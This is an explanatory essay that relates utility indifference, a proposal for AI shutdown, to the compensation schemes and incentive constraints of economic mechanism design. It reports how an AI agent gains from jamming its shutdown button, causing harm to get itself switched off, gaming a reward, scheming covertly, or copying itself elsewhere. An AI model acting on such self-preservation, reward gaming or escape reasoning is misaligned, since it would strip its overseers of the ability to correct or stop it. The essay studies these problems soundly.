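# Utility indifference for AI shutdown and the incentive constraints of mechanism design

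## Utility indifference and incentive constraints explained

Utility indifference is a proposal for building an AI agent that does not resist being shut down. The designers add a correction to the agent's utility function, the numerical scale on which it ranks outcomes, so that the agent expects the same score whether someone switches it off or lets it keep running. The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, credits that report with the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility, an AI's disposition to tolerate or assist correction by its developers, including shutdown.

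Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people. Since the 1970s, its theorists have worked out what a scheme must offer people so that they join willingly and then behave as the designer intends. An AI that accepts shutdown because its utility function compensates it for the loss looks like a participant in such a scheme. If the two cases are equivalent, economists already knew much of what AI researchers later worked out independently.

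### Why a goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Work on utility indifference mostly concerns agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent assigns a number, its utility, to every outcome. For each available action, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. For example, an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 5 to the agent, so it will swap that chance for a certain 6. Saying that the agent "wants" something or "would pay" for it means only that getting it or paying for it has a higher total than the alternative.

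Such an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. The agent in Arbital's example makes paperclips, and it resists because it expects that fewer paperclips will exist if somebody switches it off. The argument requires only that the agent's goal is better achieved with the agent running than without it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, therefore apply it to almost any utility function, following earlier work by Stephen Omohundro.

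Two quick remedies fail. The first is to write a shutdown routine into the agent's code and leave its goal alone. Arbital points out that an agent will delete the routine if it understands its own code, can edit it, and still has paperclips as its goal. The second is to penalise the agent for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have a reason to look for ways to influence the programmers that the definition of "deception" misses. They think it would be a mistake to build an agent that runs this search, even if the search fails. They wanted a system in which the incentive to resist never arises, rather than "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

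### The shutdown problem in three steps

*Corrigibility* uses the shutdown problem as its test case. The problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to prevent or cause the press. Soares and colleagues wanted a model simple enough to prove things about, and did not expect anyone to fit real machines with such buttons.

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. The probability of a press can depend on a1, since the agent might use a1 to reassure the programmers or jam the button.

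Two utility functions are in play. Normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at stating what they want done. They do not fully trust it, which is why they want a button. Shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
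3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination scores the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. Write v_N(a1) for the normal utility the agent expects after action a1 if no press comes, v_S(a1) for the shutdown utility it expects after a1 if a press does come, and p for the probability of a press. The agent's expected utility is then

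(1 − p) × v_N(a1) + p × v_S(a1).

Unless the two values are equal, the agent can gain by shifting p. Suppose continuing is worth 100, shutdown is worth 10, and p, the chance of a press, is 0.2. The agent expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. If it could jam the button for certain, it would expect 100, so it would give up as much as 18 units of its own utility to do so.

Making shutdown more attractive replaces the agent's incentive to prevent it with an incentive to cause it. At a shutdown value of 150, the same agent has an expected utility of 110 and would give up as much as 40 to guarantee that the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove in general that both incentives arise, and they regard the second as potentially very dangerous. An agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers will press it.

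Setting the shutdown value at exactly 100 works in the toy case, but the agent's prospects will change after the designers choose that number, so the correction has to change with them. Suppose the agent wins a lottery, so that continuing is now worth 150 while shutdown still brings 100. It expects 140, so jamming the button is worth up to 10 to it. If its prospects instead fall to 60, it has a reason to try to get the button pressed.

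### Armstrong's correction and the compensation term

In Armstrong's original scenario, someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A sufficiently capable AI would add the detonator to the things it had to seize. But suppose the AI valued its own destruction as much as a successful defection. Armstrong reasoned that seizing the detonator would then be wasted effort, so the AI would most likely defect without doing so, leaving the person with a working detonator.

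Armstrong produces this indifference by making the explosion depend on a chance event, X. Among all possible worlds that share the same history up to X, let U(E1) be the average utility of those in which X sets off the explosives, and U(E0) the average utility of those in which it does not. Worlds without an explosion keep their original utility. Each world with an explosion gets its original utility minus U(E1) plus U(E0). Both groups then average U(E0), so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds of an explosion.

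The designers need access to the utility function for this, but they don't need to understand what it will lead the AI to do, which was a large part of the appeal. In the discussion under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum version of the proposal, one reader could not imagine how being blown up could have the same utility as being in control. The reply was that the designers, or the AI itself, create the utility function, so the two are equal if whoever writes the function makes them equal.

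Armstrong preferred X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability would stay constant. The probability of a button press is less stable, because people press the button and the agent can influence them. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) used an "indifferent" agent to address the related problem of agents manipulating the process by which they acquire their values. Soares and colleagues adapted the technique to the button.

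Their version leaves U_N alone when no press comes. When a press does come, the agent receives U_S plus a compensation term, f(a1), which depends on its first action. Its expected utility becomes

(1 − p) × v_N(a1) + p × (v_S(a1) + f(a1)).

For p to make no difference, the two bracketed prospects must be equal: v_S(a1) + f(a1) = v_N(a1). Solving for f and writing out the expectations gives

f(a1) = E[U_N given no press; a1] − E[U_S given press; a1].

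Substituting this into the expected utility cancels v_S and leaves (1 − p) × v_N(a1) + p × v_N(a1), which equals v_N(a1). The agent therefore picks the first action with the highest v_N, regardless of the probability of a press.

After a press, the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest, so it shuts down, as the first desideratum requires. The term f doesn't affect this choice. By the time the agent chooses a2, its first action is in the past and f(a1) is a fixed number, and adding the same number to every option leaves their order unchanged. The definition of f is therefore not circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press and the agent chooses what to do using a utility function that contains f.

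In the running example, f is 100 − 10 = 90. The agent now gets 10 + 90 = 100 if the button is pressed and 100 if it is not. It would not give up even 1 unit to jam the button, because that would leave it with 99. This works only if f is exactly 90. With f = 100, a press is worth 110, so the agent expects 102 and would gain 8 by making the press certain. With f = 80, it expects 98 and would give up as much as 2 to block the press.

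The payment also depends on the first action. If another action would raise the value of continuing to 120 and leave shutdown at 10, then f for that action is 110. The payment is based on the expected value of continuing, not the result the agent would actually have had. If the 100 represents an even chance of 200 or nothing, an agent that shuts down gets 100 however the gamble would have turned out.

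Armstrong's *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (2017) generalises the formula. To move an agent from one reward and policy to another without giving it a reason to resist or cause the change, the designers must compensate it for the difference between the two expected values, as the agent itself estimates them. *Corrigibility* had already reported serious problems with this kind of compensation. The compensated agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button, and it can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever events turn out badly for it.

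### Principals, agents and the two constraints

In economics, the principal sets the terms and the agent acts under them. In the standard version, which Stole (1993) presents in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, the principal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and an agent who declines it gets an alternative of known value. The principal's main tool is the transfer, a payment in money or utility that depends on an outcome or on something the agent reports.

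Two sorts of ignorance stand in the principal's way, and Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates each with a small numerical case. The agent may know something that bears on the right decision and that the principal cannot check. Economists call this private information the agent's type. Or the agent may do something that the principal cannot see, such as slacking. In either case the principal has to make the desired behaviour worth the agent's while, which comes down to a pair of inequalities:

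- Participation constraint: expected utility under the scheme ≥ utility of the best alternative to joining it.
- Incentive-compatibility constraint: expected utility from reporting or acting as intended ≥ expected utility from any deviation.

Economists also call the participation constraint "individual rationality". Leonid Hurwicz introduced the notion of incentive compatibility in 1972. The participation constraint compares the intended behaviour with staying out of the scheme, while the incentive compatibility constraint compares it with joining and then cheating. A scheme can satisfy one constraint and violate the other.

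Myerson's employment example shows how the two can differ. A project needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds half the time under a diligent manager, but only a quarter of the time under one who abuses the position and gains 30 in hidden benefits. The investors cannot observe whether the manager is diligent. They can pay the manager a net sum w if the project succeeds and keep the manager's stake of 50 if it fails. The manager's alternative to taking the job is worth 0.

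The manager will take the job and work diligently only if 0.5w − 0.5 × 50 ≥ 0, which means that w must be at least 50. That is the participation constraint. Incentive compatibility requires that diligence pay at least as well as abuse:

0.5w − 0.5 × 50 ≥ 30 + 0.25w − 0.75 × 50.

This gives w ≥ 70. Investors who want to keep as much as they can will pay exactly 70. The manager then expects 10 from diligence, 10 from abuse, and 0 from staying at home.

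A constraint binds when it holds with equality, as incentive compatibility does here. The manager is therefore indifferent between diligence and abuse, the two options this constraint compares. The manager still prefers having the job to not having it, because the participation constraint holds with 10 to spare. Saying that an agent is indifferent is therefore incomplete without naming the options.

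Constraints bind because principals avoid paying more than they need to. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, gives the argument for a standard hidden-effort model. If the participation constraint had slack, the principal could lower the agent's utility from every payment by the same amount. This would make the principal better off without changing how the agent compares effort levels. Myerson's investors cannot lower the manager's payoffs in this way, because the manager has only 50 to lose and they already take all of it on failure.

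### Private information and the revelation principle

Myerson's other example, the sale of a single object, centers on types. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 100 or 20 to the buyer. Each trader knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's reported value is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between the two.

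This sounds fair, but it rewards lying. An honest seller whose true value is 0 sells at 10 to one kind of buyer and at 50 to the other, for an expected profit of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30. If the same seller claimed a value of 80, only the higher-value buyer would buy, but the price would be 90 and the expected profit 0.5 × 90 = 45.

Myerson's fix makes lying less profitable. Call a seller with value 0 or a buyer with value 100 "eager", and the other types "reluctant". Two eager traders still trade at 50. When only one of them is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager trader a profit of 20. An honest eager seller now expects 0.5 × (5/6) × 20 + 0.5 × 50, or about 33.3. Posing as reluctant would bring 0.5 × (5/6) × 80, which is also about 33.3, so the eager seller's incentive constraint binds. The reluctant seller values the object at 80 and only ever sells it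 for 80, so it makes no profit and its participation constraint binds. Holmstrom derives the same pattern for a buyer facing suppliers whose costs are private. The high-cost supplier is indifferent about taking part, and the low-cost supplier is indifferent about posing as high-cost.

With this repair, the mediator has a 1/12 probability of failing to arrange a sale that would have benefited both traders. No incentive-compatible plan that the traders would willingly join does better in this example.

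How good the plan looks depends on how much the traders know. Ex ante, before they learn their own values, each expects a profit of about 16.7. At the interim stage, when each knows their own type but not the other's, an eager trader expects 33.3 and a reluctant one expects zero. Ex post, once everything is known, a pair may find that they missed a sale that would have suited them both. A participation or incentive constraint can apply at any of these stages, and satisfying it at one stage does not guarantee that it holds at the next.

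The revelation principle lets Myerson rule out every rival plan, including those under which people lie. According to this principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of some mechanism that asks people for their types and makes honest reporting their best choice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sketches a proof that constructs this honest mechanism from the original one. The new mechanism takes each person's reported type and applies the strategy that type would have used in the original, including any lies. If someone could gain by misreporting their type to the new mechanism, they could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

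In the split-the-difference sale, for instance, one equilibrium has the seller always claiming 80 and the buyer reporting honestly. An equivalent mechanism in which both report honestly ignores the seller's report and sells at 90 whenever the buyer reports 100.

### Matching the parts

Treating the shutdown problem as a mechanism design problem requires an economic counterpart for each of its parts. The table lists the natural candidates and marks the disputed matches.

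| Shutdown problem | Economic counterpart | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, who choose U | Principal | No |
| AI | Agent | Yes: the programmers also choose what it values |
| Button press | Outcome that triggers a transfer, or a report from the principal | Yes: which of the two |
| Programmers' private judgement that something is wrong | Type | Yes: the principal's side holds it, not the agent |
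| Compensation term, f(a1) | Transfer | Yes: whether a term in a utility function is a payment |
| Continued operation, worth v_N(a1) | Best alternative in the participation constraint | Yes: whether the AI is free to choose it |
| Tampering with the button | Deviation that incentive compatibility must deter | No |
| Equal expected utility with and without a press | Binding constraint | Yes: which constraint binds |

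## The case that utility indifference is a known compensation scheme

Nobody appears to have published the specific charge that utility indifference repeats old economics. Published work does include a broader complaint that AI researchers coin new words for old incentive problems, and a friendlier suggestion that they borrow from contract theory. The specific charge has to be assembled from work unrelated to AI, mainly the theories of costless messages and office politics. The individual results belong to named economists, but the claim that they add up to utility indifference is a reconstruction. A critic pressing that claim as hard as possible could argue as follows.

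### Two demands and one price

The programmers want an agent that has no reason to prevent a press of the shutdown button and no reason to cause one. Write x for everything the agent expects to receive after a press, which is v_S(a1) + f(a1), and suppose that the agent can raise or lower the chance of a press at no cost. If x is less than v_N(a1), the agent gains by making a press less likely. To remove the reason to prevent a press, the programmers therefore need

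x ≥ v_N(a1).

If x is more than v_N(a1), the agent gains by making a press more likely. To remove the reason to cause one, they need

x ≤ v_N(a1).

Only x = v_N(a1) meets both demands, and solving it for f gives the compensation term. Nothing in the argument is peculiar to machines.

Soares and colleagues come close to this description when they call f a bonus and a penalty. The bonus "compensates the agent" for the utility it would have had without a press, and the penalty takes away the utility it expects from shutting down. In the running example, the bonus is 100 and the penalty is 10, so f is again 90.

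Exact equality is necessary only because this argument assumes that tampering doesn't reduce the agent's utility. Suppose instead that the agent loses 4 units of utility if it either jams the button or guarantees a press, and that the chance of a press is otherwise 0.2. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 80 + 0.2x. Jamming yields 100 − 4 = 96, which is no better if x is at least 80. Guaranteeing a press yields x − 4, which is no better if x is at most 105. Any payoff from 80 to 105 therefore removes the incentive to tamper. Soares and colleagues note in passing that approximate values may suffice while manipulation carries a large enough loss, and that the margin closes as the loss shrinks. For a very capable AI, the loss would presumably be small.

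### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call communication "cheap talk" when the messages themselves do not affect anyone's payoff. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, analyse a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who does not but has to act. Their one substantive assumption is that the sender's payoff depends on what the receiver does and not on the facts. Examples of such senders are a salesperson on commission and a lawyer who wants a favourable ruling. In such a game, every message the sender uses in equilibrium must yield the same payoff for the sender.

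The same pair of inequalities explains this. Suppose a sender says "wet" when it is raining and "dry" when it is not. This makes sense only if "wet" gives the sender at least as much utility as "dry" when it is raining, and "dry" gives at least as much as "wet" when it is not. A sender who valued the receiver's responses differently in different weather could strictly prefer the accurate message in both cases, but a sender whose valuation never changes can meet both conditions only if the two messages give equal utility.

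In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. The think tank gets 1, 2 or 0 respectively, whichever reform is good. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be. The lawmaker will consider passing a reform only if at least three-quarters sure that it is good. If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2, so the lawmaker cannot believe every recommendation. In the equilibrium that works, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good and a third of the time when it is bad. A recommendation of reform 2 therefore makes the lawmaker exactly three-quarters sure, and the lawmaker passes it half the time and otherwise does nothing. Recommending reform 2 is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the think tank, the same as recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always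 passes.

Here the AI is the sender, and the fact at issue is whether something has gone wrong that the programmers would want to stop. The message is whether a press occurs, which by assumption the AI can influence without giving anything up. If the AI values running and stopping in the same way whether or not something has gone wrong, then a press can track the facts only if the AI does equally well with and without it, which is the condition utility indifference imposes.

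The match is good but narrower than it may look. Lipnowski and Ravid's equality covers only the messages the sender actually uses, and an unused message can give it a lower payoff. Similarly, if nobody will ever press the button, the AI only has to do no better with a press than without one. The shutdown problem needs the full equality because the programmers expect to use the button sometimes. The think tank's game also has no payments. The lawmaker's coin toss makes the two recommendations equally good for the think tank, whereas the programmers make a press and no press equally good for the AI by adding f. The two problems share the condition that has to hold, but economists would have to look elsewhere for the device that makes it hold.

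The indifference condition is a weak foundation because, as *Robust Communication* observes, an indifferent sender has no incentive to be honest. An indifferent AI likewise gains nothing by keeping its button in working order. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) gives the receiver some private information. A sender who was indifferent whatever the facts may then be indifferent under one set of facts and strictly prefer one message under another. In one of the paper's examples, the sender's best cheap-talk payoff would require indifference in both cases, which the paper proves is unattainable. Programmers who watch an AI and form their own opinion of it are also receivers with private information.

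### Participation, incentive compatibility or both

An economist would ask which constraint is binding in this equality, and the answer depends on what else the AI could do. The table uses the running example, in which continued operation is worth 100 and the chance of a press is 0.2. As before, x is the AI's payoff after a press.

| What the AI could do instead | Condition that removes the temptation | Constraint |
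|---|---|---|
| Ignore a press and go on collecting normal utility | x ≥ 100 | Participation, at the time of the press |
| Leave the scheme at the outset, so that no press can affect it | 80 + 0.2x ≥ 100, so x ≥ 100 | Participation, ex ante |
| Stay in the scheme and jam the button | 80 + 0.2x ≥ 100, so x ≥ 100 | Incentive compatibility |
| Stay in the scheme and bring about a press | 80 + 0.2x ≥ x, so x ≤ 100 | Incentive compatibility |

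Leaving the scheme and jamming the button have the same condition because they are the same act. For Myerson's manager, staying at home paid nothing and abusing the job paid 10, so the participation and incentive constraints required different wages. When the button is free to jam, the two constraints are identical, and the lower bound on x can be called either one.

Only the temptation to bring about a press puts an upper limit on x, and that is an incentive constraint on any reading. Holmstrom's argument that participation binds because the principal wants to pay as little as possible does not carry over easily, since programmers save no money by keeping f small. Saying that utility indifference "is just the participation constraint" therefore explains only the lower limit. The defensible version of the claim is that an incentive constraint sets the upper limit, while the lower limit can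 be called either a participation constraint or an incentive constraint.

The equality can also hold without a participation constraint. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a miner whose employer cannot see whether the miner works hard. The paper stipulates that the miner has no other job to go to and cannot choose unemployment. The smallest bonus for finding gold that makes hard work worthwhile is 100, and paying it raises the employer's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433. At that bonus the miner is indifferent between working hard and shirking. An AI resembles the miner if it can tamper with its button but cannot escape the sealed computer it runs on, but an AI that could copy itself to another machine has an outside option, as Myerson's manager did.

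### Employees who lobby their managers

The economics of organisations has a device that cheap talk lacks, a payment that makes somebody stop caring about another person's decision. The central work is Paul Milgrom's *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design* (1987), a working paper that became a journal article the next year. It considers employees whose managers have discretion over matters that affect them, such as promotions and transfers. If the contract does not compensate employees for the effects of those decisions, they will spend time trying to influence the decisions. Milgrom calls these efforts influence activities. The firm loses time that employees could have spent on production.

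The figures from the shutdown example also fit this case. If an employee's current post is worth 100 to them and a transfer would leave them with 10, full compensation is 90, and a promise of exactly 90 ends the lobbying. The employee would still resist a transfer if promised less, and would start lobbying for one if promised more.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990) reach a similar conclusion when they ask why the whole economy is not one big firm. In principle, a head office could leave its divisions alone when they were doing well and intervene only when that would improve matters. Milgrom and Roberts reply that the authority to intervene wisely is also the authority to intervene unwisely. Some people would gain from unwise interventions and others would lose, so people would spend resources "to bring them about or to prevent them". Milgrom and Roberts count this waste, together with the cost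 of the firm's efforts to control it, as "influence costs". Programmers who let an AI run and press a shutdown button only when something is wrong are attempting the same selective intervention. The two kinds of waste correspond to the two things that Soares and colleagues do not want the AI to do, which are causing the button to be pressed and preventing it from being pressed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a workplace example from AI research. A robot at a concert venue first works on the door, giving wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later works at the bar, where it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Humans check only 1% of attendees. The robot can expect a total reward of about 0.50 per attendee if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to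 everybody, so it gives them to everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is a corrective reward when the robot changes jobs, equal to what it would have earned from then on under the door reward minus what it now expects to earn at the bar. Extra wristbands then bring no gain, because the correction deducts the extra bar reward in advance. They describe the method as "compensating the agent" for the rewards it loses through the change.

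Although compensation works well, firms seldom pay it in full. Milgrom attributes this to the cost of changing jobs. An employee who could move to an equally good job at no cost would leave after any unwelcome decision unless the firm made up the loss, so the participation constraint would force the firm to compensate. When moving is costly, the firm can keep its employees without compensating them fully, and an efficient contract will usually leave some losses uncovered. Milgrom and Roberts add reasons that apply to contracts in general. Nobody can list every decision a manager might take, and a contract can depend only on facts that both sides know and a court can check. How much an employee minds a transfer is not such a fact, and the employee would have good reason to exaggerate if the firm asked.

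Economists therefore look for other remedies. In related work, Milgrom and a co-author consider three: limiting employees' access to decision makers, changing the criteria for decisions to favour people who do productive work well, and paying employees directly to spend their effort as the firm would like. They find that an efficiently designed organisation uses such payments only as a last resort. In his employment paper, Milgrom recommends limiting managers' discretion, above all over decisions that matter greatly to the employees concerned but very little to the firm. For example, a firm could allocate offices by seniority, so that employees would have no reason to lobby for them.

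This complicates the rediscovery view. The economists understood that full compensation would end the lobbying, but they mostly advised against relying on it. Their preferred remedy, limiting discretion, also suits the button poorly. It would bind the programmers to rules about when they may press, and they want the button for errors they have not foreseen. Shutting down a faulty AI matters a great deal to both the programmers and the AI, so by Milgrom's criterion it is a bad candidate for a fixed rule. However, some of the obstacles to compensation look smaller for an AI. The programmers write its utility function, and the correction uses the agent's own estimates, so nobody has to ask it how much it minds being shut down. On the strongest form of the rediscovery view, utility indifference is the compensation contract that Milgrom's firms would have used if they had been able to write it.

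### Who makes the general charge

Rauba and colleagues say outright that AI safety has been renaming ideas from economics. Their paper concerns systems in which a supervisor, either a person or a language model, assigns subtasks to other models and combines the results. They argue that such a system becomes a principal-agent problem when the subordinate models know things the supervisor does not and have different goals. They attribute the knowledge gap to limited context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), model weights that nobody can readily interpret, and reasoning that the supervisor never sees.

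Their main case is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share. Earlier researchers distinguished "covert subversion", where a model secretly works against its developers now, from "deferred subversion", where it behaves well until it has won their trust. Rauba and colleagues find both labels unnecessary. They classify covert subversion as moral hazard, the economists' term for hidden action, and deferred subversion as adverse selection, the problem of hidden information about what sort of agent one is dealing with.

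This translation is reasonable, though looser than the tone suggests. Economists distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard by whether the problem arises before or after the parties sign a contract. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what signing a contract means for a language model, and propose public release as the nearest equivalent. They also say that economics prescribes concrete remedies, but their research agenda for AI consists largely of questions, such as what a contract that made models reveal their capabilities would look like. The compensation term would fit easily into their framework, in which every mechanism has a decision rule and a transfer rule, but they do not discuss it and cite no papers on corrigibility.

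*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI's reward function to an incomplete contract, one that does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Designers leave gaps in rewards for many of the same reasons that lawyers leave gaps in contracts. They cannot think of everything, and some of what they care about is too hard to write down. The paper lists corrigibility among the resulting alignment problems and describes the aim as AI that values shutdown as humans do or is at least indifferent to it.

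They come closest to the compensation term when they discuss renegotiation. If a contract turns out to call for the wrong action, the principal normally has to pay the agent to accept a new one, and the old contract determines where the bargaining starts. They infer that a strategic AI may need to be "bought out" of its original reward function. In the running example the buyout payment would be 90, the same as f, though they do not make this calculation themselves. They offer the buyout idea as speculation about future systems and do not connect it with the formula in *Corrigibility*, although they cite that paper.

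Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also borrow a result that is closer to Milgrom's advice. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, an agent puts less effort into learning about its environment if the principal has both the authority and the information to overrule it. The principal may do better by staying uninformed, which makes a promise not to interfere believable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may face a similar trade-off between giving people enough information to oversee an AI and maintaining its performance. Their main recommendation, which has little to do with payments, is to build AI that can use a community's norms to fill the gaps in its instructions, as a person hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase that the contract never mentioned.

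### Same mathematics, earlier date, no citation

Calling utility indifference a rediscovery makes three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The mathematical claim is sound for the equality, since opposite inequalities force the same result for a think tank, an employee and an AI, and the same subtraction gives the payment that produces it. But the argument is only two lines long, so two groups could easily arrive at it independently. It also covers only part of what AI researchers wanted to know. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), which sets out utility indifference as an algorithm, needs four further conditions to show that the algorithm makes an AI obey shutdown instructions and benefits its user, and the equality guarantees none of them. The human must remain vigilant and keep the ability to shut down any subagents, while the AI must regard every possible instruction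 as having some chance of arriving and must lose nothing by being cautious.

Milgrom's working paper precedes Armstrong's report by 23 years. The cheap-talk result is weaker evidence that economists came first, because Lipnowski and Ravid published it a decade after Armstrong's report. But they say their characterisation is essentially a special case of one that Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart gave in 2003, and they credit Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh with noticing in 2010 what the sender's indifference implies. So economists had the general theorem before Armstrong wrote, and were working out this consequence at about the same time. It is much clearer that economists were first to the idea of compensating people so that they stop interfering with a decision.

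The reference lists support the third claim. Soares and colleagues cite eight works, none on mechanism design. The nearest to economics is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which they cite for the definition of a rational agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite 26 works, none on economics, although they write of compensating the agent. There is neglect on the other side too, since neither Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield nor Rauba and colleagues cite Milgrom's work on influence activities, the closest economic precedent for the button problem.

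A missing citation does not show that anyone was ignorant of the earlier work, and it did little harm for a formula this simple. Overlooking what economists had already learned about compensation would do more harm. They had found, for example, that people who will receive full damages if a contract is broken tend to rely too heavily on the promise, and they had proved impossibility theorems that limit any scheme of payments.

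Some recent work does draw on both fields. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls the developer the "principal" and thanks Gabriel Carroll, an economist who works on mechanism design, for comments. The paper cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield for the point that designers cannot list every channel through which an AI might block a correction. It also cites Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who study predictions that guide decisions, for the warning that a system rewarded for accuracy may steer towards whichever action is easiest to predict. Hudson's proposal, however, rewards each action as though the agent had refused the update and adds a small bonus for accepting, rather than compensating the agent for what it loses in the update.

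## The case that AI shutdown is a different problem

Nobody appears to have published a defence of utility indifference against the charge that it rediscovers mechanism design, but one could draw on the reasons AI researchers have given for treating an AI differently from an employee: its developers write its preferences, compensation in utility is free, the humans hold the private information that matters, and it may be impossible to enforce any contract against a powerful AI. An economist could answer some of these reasons more easily than others.

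### Writing preferences instead of taking them as given

Mechanism designers start from what people already want. Myerson's investors cannot make the manager dislike the 30 in hidden benefits, so they set the pay to make diligence worth as much to the manager as those benefits. An AI's developers hope to choose what it wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) compare the human to a company and the robot to its employee, but they add that an artificial agent has no "inherent" misalignment with its user. Conflict arises only because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation, a difficulty they liken to incomplete contracts.

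Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown in the first place. They argue that if a toaster burns the bread, its designer should not add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. On this view, the usual incentive scheme is like the refrigerating element because it only offsets an agent's incentive to resist, and the AI developer should instead design the agent without that incentive.

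It is less clear whether the compensation term is a rewritten preference or a payment. The term is part of the agent's utility function, so the agent has no separate preference for running that the term must offset. But an employee who loses 90 by moving to another post and is paid 90 for it has no overall preference for staying either. The algebra is the same in both cases, and the cases differ only if the payment might not arrive. The employee has to trust the firm to pay after the move, whereas the AI already counts the 90 in the value it assigns to being shut down.

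An economist would reply that developers may not be able to write an AI's preferences at all. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats those preferences as an unknown by-product of training. Developers first train a model to predict text and then modify it in complicated ways, so they do not know what it ends up optimising for. The paper divides the AI's payoff into a utility that the designer cannot observe and a reward that the designer sets, which is the usual starting point of mechanism design.

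In the running example, suppose training has left the AI valuing continued operation at either 100 or 130, and the developers cannot tell which. Shutdown is worth 10 to the AI in both cases, and the developers can still compensate it with a reward it cares about. A reward of 90 gives an AI that values operation at 130 a reason to resist shutdown, while a reward of 120 gives one that values it at 100 a reason to get the button pressed. If the developers ask, an AI with the lower value gains by claiming the higher one, just as Milgrom's employee would exaggerate how much a transfer hurts.

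This reply applies well to AI systems as developers now train them. It applies less well to the problem that Soares and colleagues posed, because they assumed that developers could install any utility function and asked which one to choose, a question economists seldom have reason to ask.

### Payments that cost nobody anything

A firm that pays a transferred employee 90 is 90 poorer, but programmers can add 90 to the utility an AI assigns to a button press without making anyone poorer. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) observes that training rewards affect the principal only through the behaviour they induce. Several standard constraints on payment schemes therefore lose their force.

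Budget balance requires that payments among the participants add up to zero, or at least that the scheme needs no outside money. Rauba and colleagues include the weaker requirement in their definition of a mechanism, where total transfers to agents cannot exceed zero. A compensation term of 90 is not offset by a loss of 90 elsewhere, so theorems that need budget balance do not apply to it directly.

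Limited liability caps what an agent can lose, which is why Myerson's manager, with only 50 to forfeit, came out 10 ahead. Without the cap, the investors could have set both the reward and the forfeit at 60. Diligence would then bring the manager 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 60 = 0, abuse would bring 30 + 0.25 × 60 − 0.75 × 60 = 0, and the investors would keep the 10. Utility has no such limit, so if shutdown were worth 150 to the AI and continuing 100, the programmers would set f at −50.

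An information rent is the surplus an agent keeps because it knows something the principal does not. Myerson's eager seller earns 33.3 because it could pretend to be reluctant. Principals who pay such rents will often accept a worse decision to reduce them. Programmers don't need to make this tradeoff, since nobody has to pay for an AI's surplus utility.

Compensating the AI in utility also takes nothing from the programmers, so they can press the shutdown button whenever they think it right. By contrast, an employer who would gain 60 from transferring an employee, but must pay the employee 90 to make up for the move, will not make the transfer. That is a good result in a firm, because the employee would lose more than the employer gained. Programmers do not want to weigh the AI's loss in this way, because they distrust the utility function that measures it.

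Economists can reply that free payments make the problem easier but don't make it a new one. Bergemann and colleagues consider a case with several AI agents in which rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit. If the agents hold sufficiently distinct beliefs about one another, the designer can bring about any outcome. The scheme rewards each agent for the accuracy of what it reports about the others, using a scoring rule under which honest reporting is the agent's best choice. A second reward cancels the agent's private payoff from the intended action, so the agent has no private incentive to choose a different one. This second reward is close to what f does. Bergemann and colleagues offer the case as a benchmark and describe it as similar in spirit to a 1988 result on auctions by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean.

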